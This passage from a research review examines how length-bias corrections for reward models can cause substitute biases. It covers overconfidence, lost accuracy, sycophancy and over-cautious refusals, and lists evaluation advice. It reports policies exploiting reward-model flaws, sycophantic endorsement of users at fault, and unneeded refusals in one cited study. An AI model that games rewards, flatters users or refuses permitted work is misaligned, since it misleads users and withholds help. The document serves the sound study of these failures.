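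Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell. Higher stated confidence accounts for only 4 points of the 19-point increase.

The effect also varied between runs. With 1,000 questions, chance alone gives each run a margin of about 3 points, but the interval for accuracy under the larger penalty is 23 points wide. Some of the four policies must have lost much more accuracy than others.

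### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which this kind of reward model already scores low, so the policy learnt to sound confident. They did not check whether the reward model gave the policies' more confident answers higher scores. They cite an audit of the same reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote answers without changing their length and found that the model rewarded 10 of 17 tested attributes that a stronger judge marked down, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. The reward model therefore had other flaws that a policy could exploit, but the audit didn't test confidence.

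Even if the reward for confidence explains the small rise in stated confidence, it doesn't obviously explain why so many more answers were wrong, since a policy can sound surer while giving the same answers.

Alternatively, the shorter replies may have left out reasoning that had helped the model. That may not explain much here, because the model gives its guess and probability in a single reply, which may leave little reasoning to cut. The length figures come from UltraFeedback prompts, so the TriviaQA replies may not have got shorter at all. The MMLU results don't settle this either, because the model only had to answer with a single letter.

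Refusals could also have lowered accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not count them but consider them an unlikely cause, partly because rescaling the stated confidence can't change accuracy. That is true, but it doesn't rule out refusals, which would count as wrong answers whatever the stated confidence.

Alternatively, the penalty may have done more general damage by moving the policy further from its starting point. The comparison holds $\beta$ fixed, not the KL divergence. In the earlier Gaussian example, holding $\beta$ fixed mixed up the effect of changing a reward with the effect of moving further.

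A run that rewarded only short answers, without the reward model, would help separate these explanations. If accuracy fell as much in that run, the reward model's bias towards confident answers could not be the cause. Another test would be to prompt the penalised policies to reason at length before answering and check whether their accuracy recovered.

The classification depends on which features researchers choose to count as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues count stated confidence as spurious and TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward, which makes the result harmful substitution. If they had listed sycophancy as spurious but not confidence, the same figures would have counted as overcorrection. Under either label, the penalty made the model worse on factual questions. None of the measures tests whether people would have preferred the shorter chat answers, although the reward model was built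 to predict such preferences.

### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also discuss the best-of-64 tests described earlier, which covered the local regression from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction inside the reward model. Calibration reduced the link between reward and length across prompts, but not among responses to the same prompt.

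| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate against uncorrected choice | Same-prompt correlation, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 → +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.297 → +0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | +0.030 → +0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.022 → +0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
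| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → +0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → +0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After calibration, the four newer reward models preferred shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on mathematics. Length-controlled win rates fell below 50% for two of the five models and rose above it for two others. These differences are small, and the re-test used the same untuned setting for every reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* treats the strength of the correction as adjustable and reports that a stronger setting worked best on RewardBench.

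The other correction did better, but Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer worked on both that method and the paper on bias substitution, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The re-test did not measure confidence, sycophancy or any other feature. It therefore shows that a correction can pass one check and still make some choices worse, but not that the correction moved the bias to another feature. A developer could have found the problem by calculating the same-prompt correlation on the starting model's answers, without training a new policy. The problem was using the wrong statistic, which is easier to fix than the problem in the theorem.

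### Length and agreement with the user

If length and sycophancy are correlated in a model's answers, penalising one could change the other. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this correlation in data that Cheng, Lee and colleagues had collected from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used 14,375 answers from eight language models, all to posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. An LLM judge had labelled 39% of the answers as endorsing the poster's behaviour.

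Answers that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 109 to 140), after adjusting for the model and the post. The plain verdicts the models gave in reply to a separate question had no clear link with the length of their open-ended answers.

This evidence is observational, and the pattern may have a simple explanation. An answer that tells someone they were wrong usually has to explain why, so it tends to be longer. Shortening it would not necessarily turn it into an endorsement.

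The Gaussian model gives a rough idea of what a length penalty might do. If the lengths of answers to the same post have a standard deviation of 400 characters, shortening the average answer by 150 characters, roughly the reduction in the GRPO experiment, would raise the endorsement rate by at most about 3 points. The null result of that experiment's sycophancy test is compatible with an effect of this size, because the test had margins of about 6 points and measured whether a model gives up a right answer rather than how often it endorses.

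In other settings, correcting one bias may reduce another. Lamparth and colleagues report that Beigi, Jin and colleagues found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward verbosity also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. In such a setting, a length penalty might reduce sycophancy.

### Evidence from other experiments

Length-regularised DPO provides the clearest independent example of a fixed set giving the wrong impression. As Lamparth and colleagues report, Park, Rafailov and colleagues found that ordinary DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on preference data like that used for training, but substantially on answers from the trained policy. With a length penalty in the loss, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in that reward in 11 of 12 settings. This is evidence that the bias looked smaller on the original data, although the remaining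 bias was still towards length and not some other feature.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues report a possible case of one bias replacing another. They trained three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using PPO with a length penalty. The models' quality still declined late in training, and the researchers identified over-cautious refusals as the remaining problem. Lamparth and colleagues note that this observation was qualitative and that no policy was trained without the penalty for comparison, so the refusals might have appeared anyway.

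The evidence for overcorrection is stronger. Bu, Huo and colleagues found that two ways of reducing length bias, balancing the data and using separate heads for length and quality, lowered the reward model's overall accuracy. Both methods also more than doubled its error rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

A less worrying result comes from *side effects of length penalty in rl*, which reports experiments by Luc Feron and a colleague. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics, using GRPO with a length penalty on the models' reasoning. They had expected that shorter reasoning might be less faithful, but faithfulness rose on a test that adds hints to MMLU questions. They also saw some laziness and shortcuts, but considered none of it too concerning. Mathematics answers are checkable, so the experiments don't test what happens when a learned reward also favours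 confidence. But they suggest that the side effects of a length penalty vary between tasks.

### The survey of published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and concluded that none reported enough evidence to establish success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two the evidence comes from the re-test. Another twelve reported better results from a trained or selected policy but did not check a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's quality.

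This finding concerns missing measurements, and many of the methods may work well. The twelve with better results may have succeeded and still had side effects, or had none. Lamparth and colleagues also treat harmful substitution as possible, because a judge's win rate is only a proxy for true reward. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the policy's answers, though this is one of the features most likely to change when answers get shorter.

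### What a convincing test would include

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several additions to the usual evaluation:

- Optimise against both the original and the corrected reward, with best-of-*n* or a short training run, and compare the quality of the resulting answers.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, whichever feature the correction targets.
- Judge quality with something that doesn't share the reward's specification, since such a judge could reward the same flaws.
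- Report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction, because a change in scale acts like a change in $\beta$.
- Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families, and fit the correction on more than one fixed set.
- If quality falls, try applying only part of the correction.

The last test is to remove only part of the measured dependence on length. If removing half gives better answers than removing none, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the length term probably contained useful information, and a developer would need a different method.

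The GRPO experiment meets only some of these standards. It measures the trained policies and several features that the penalty didn't target, but it uses only one starting model and one reward model. The tests are also demanding, since even twelve training runs left the effect of the smaller penalty uncertain. Best-of-*n* takes much less compute but is a weaker test.

Lamparth and colleagues accept that no list of features can be complete. They advise developers whose corrections pass to claim only that they found no substitution among the features they measured.
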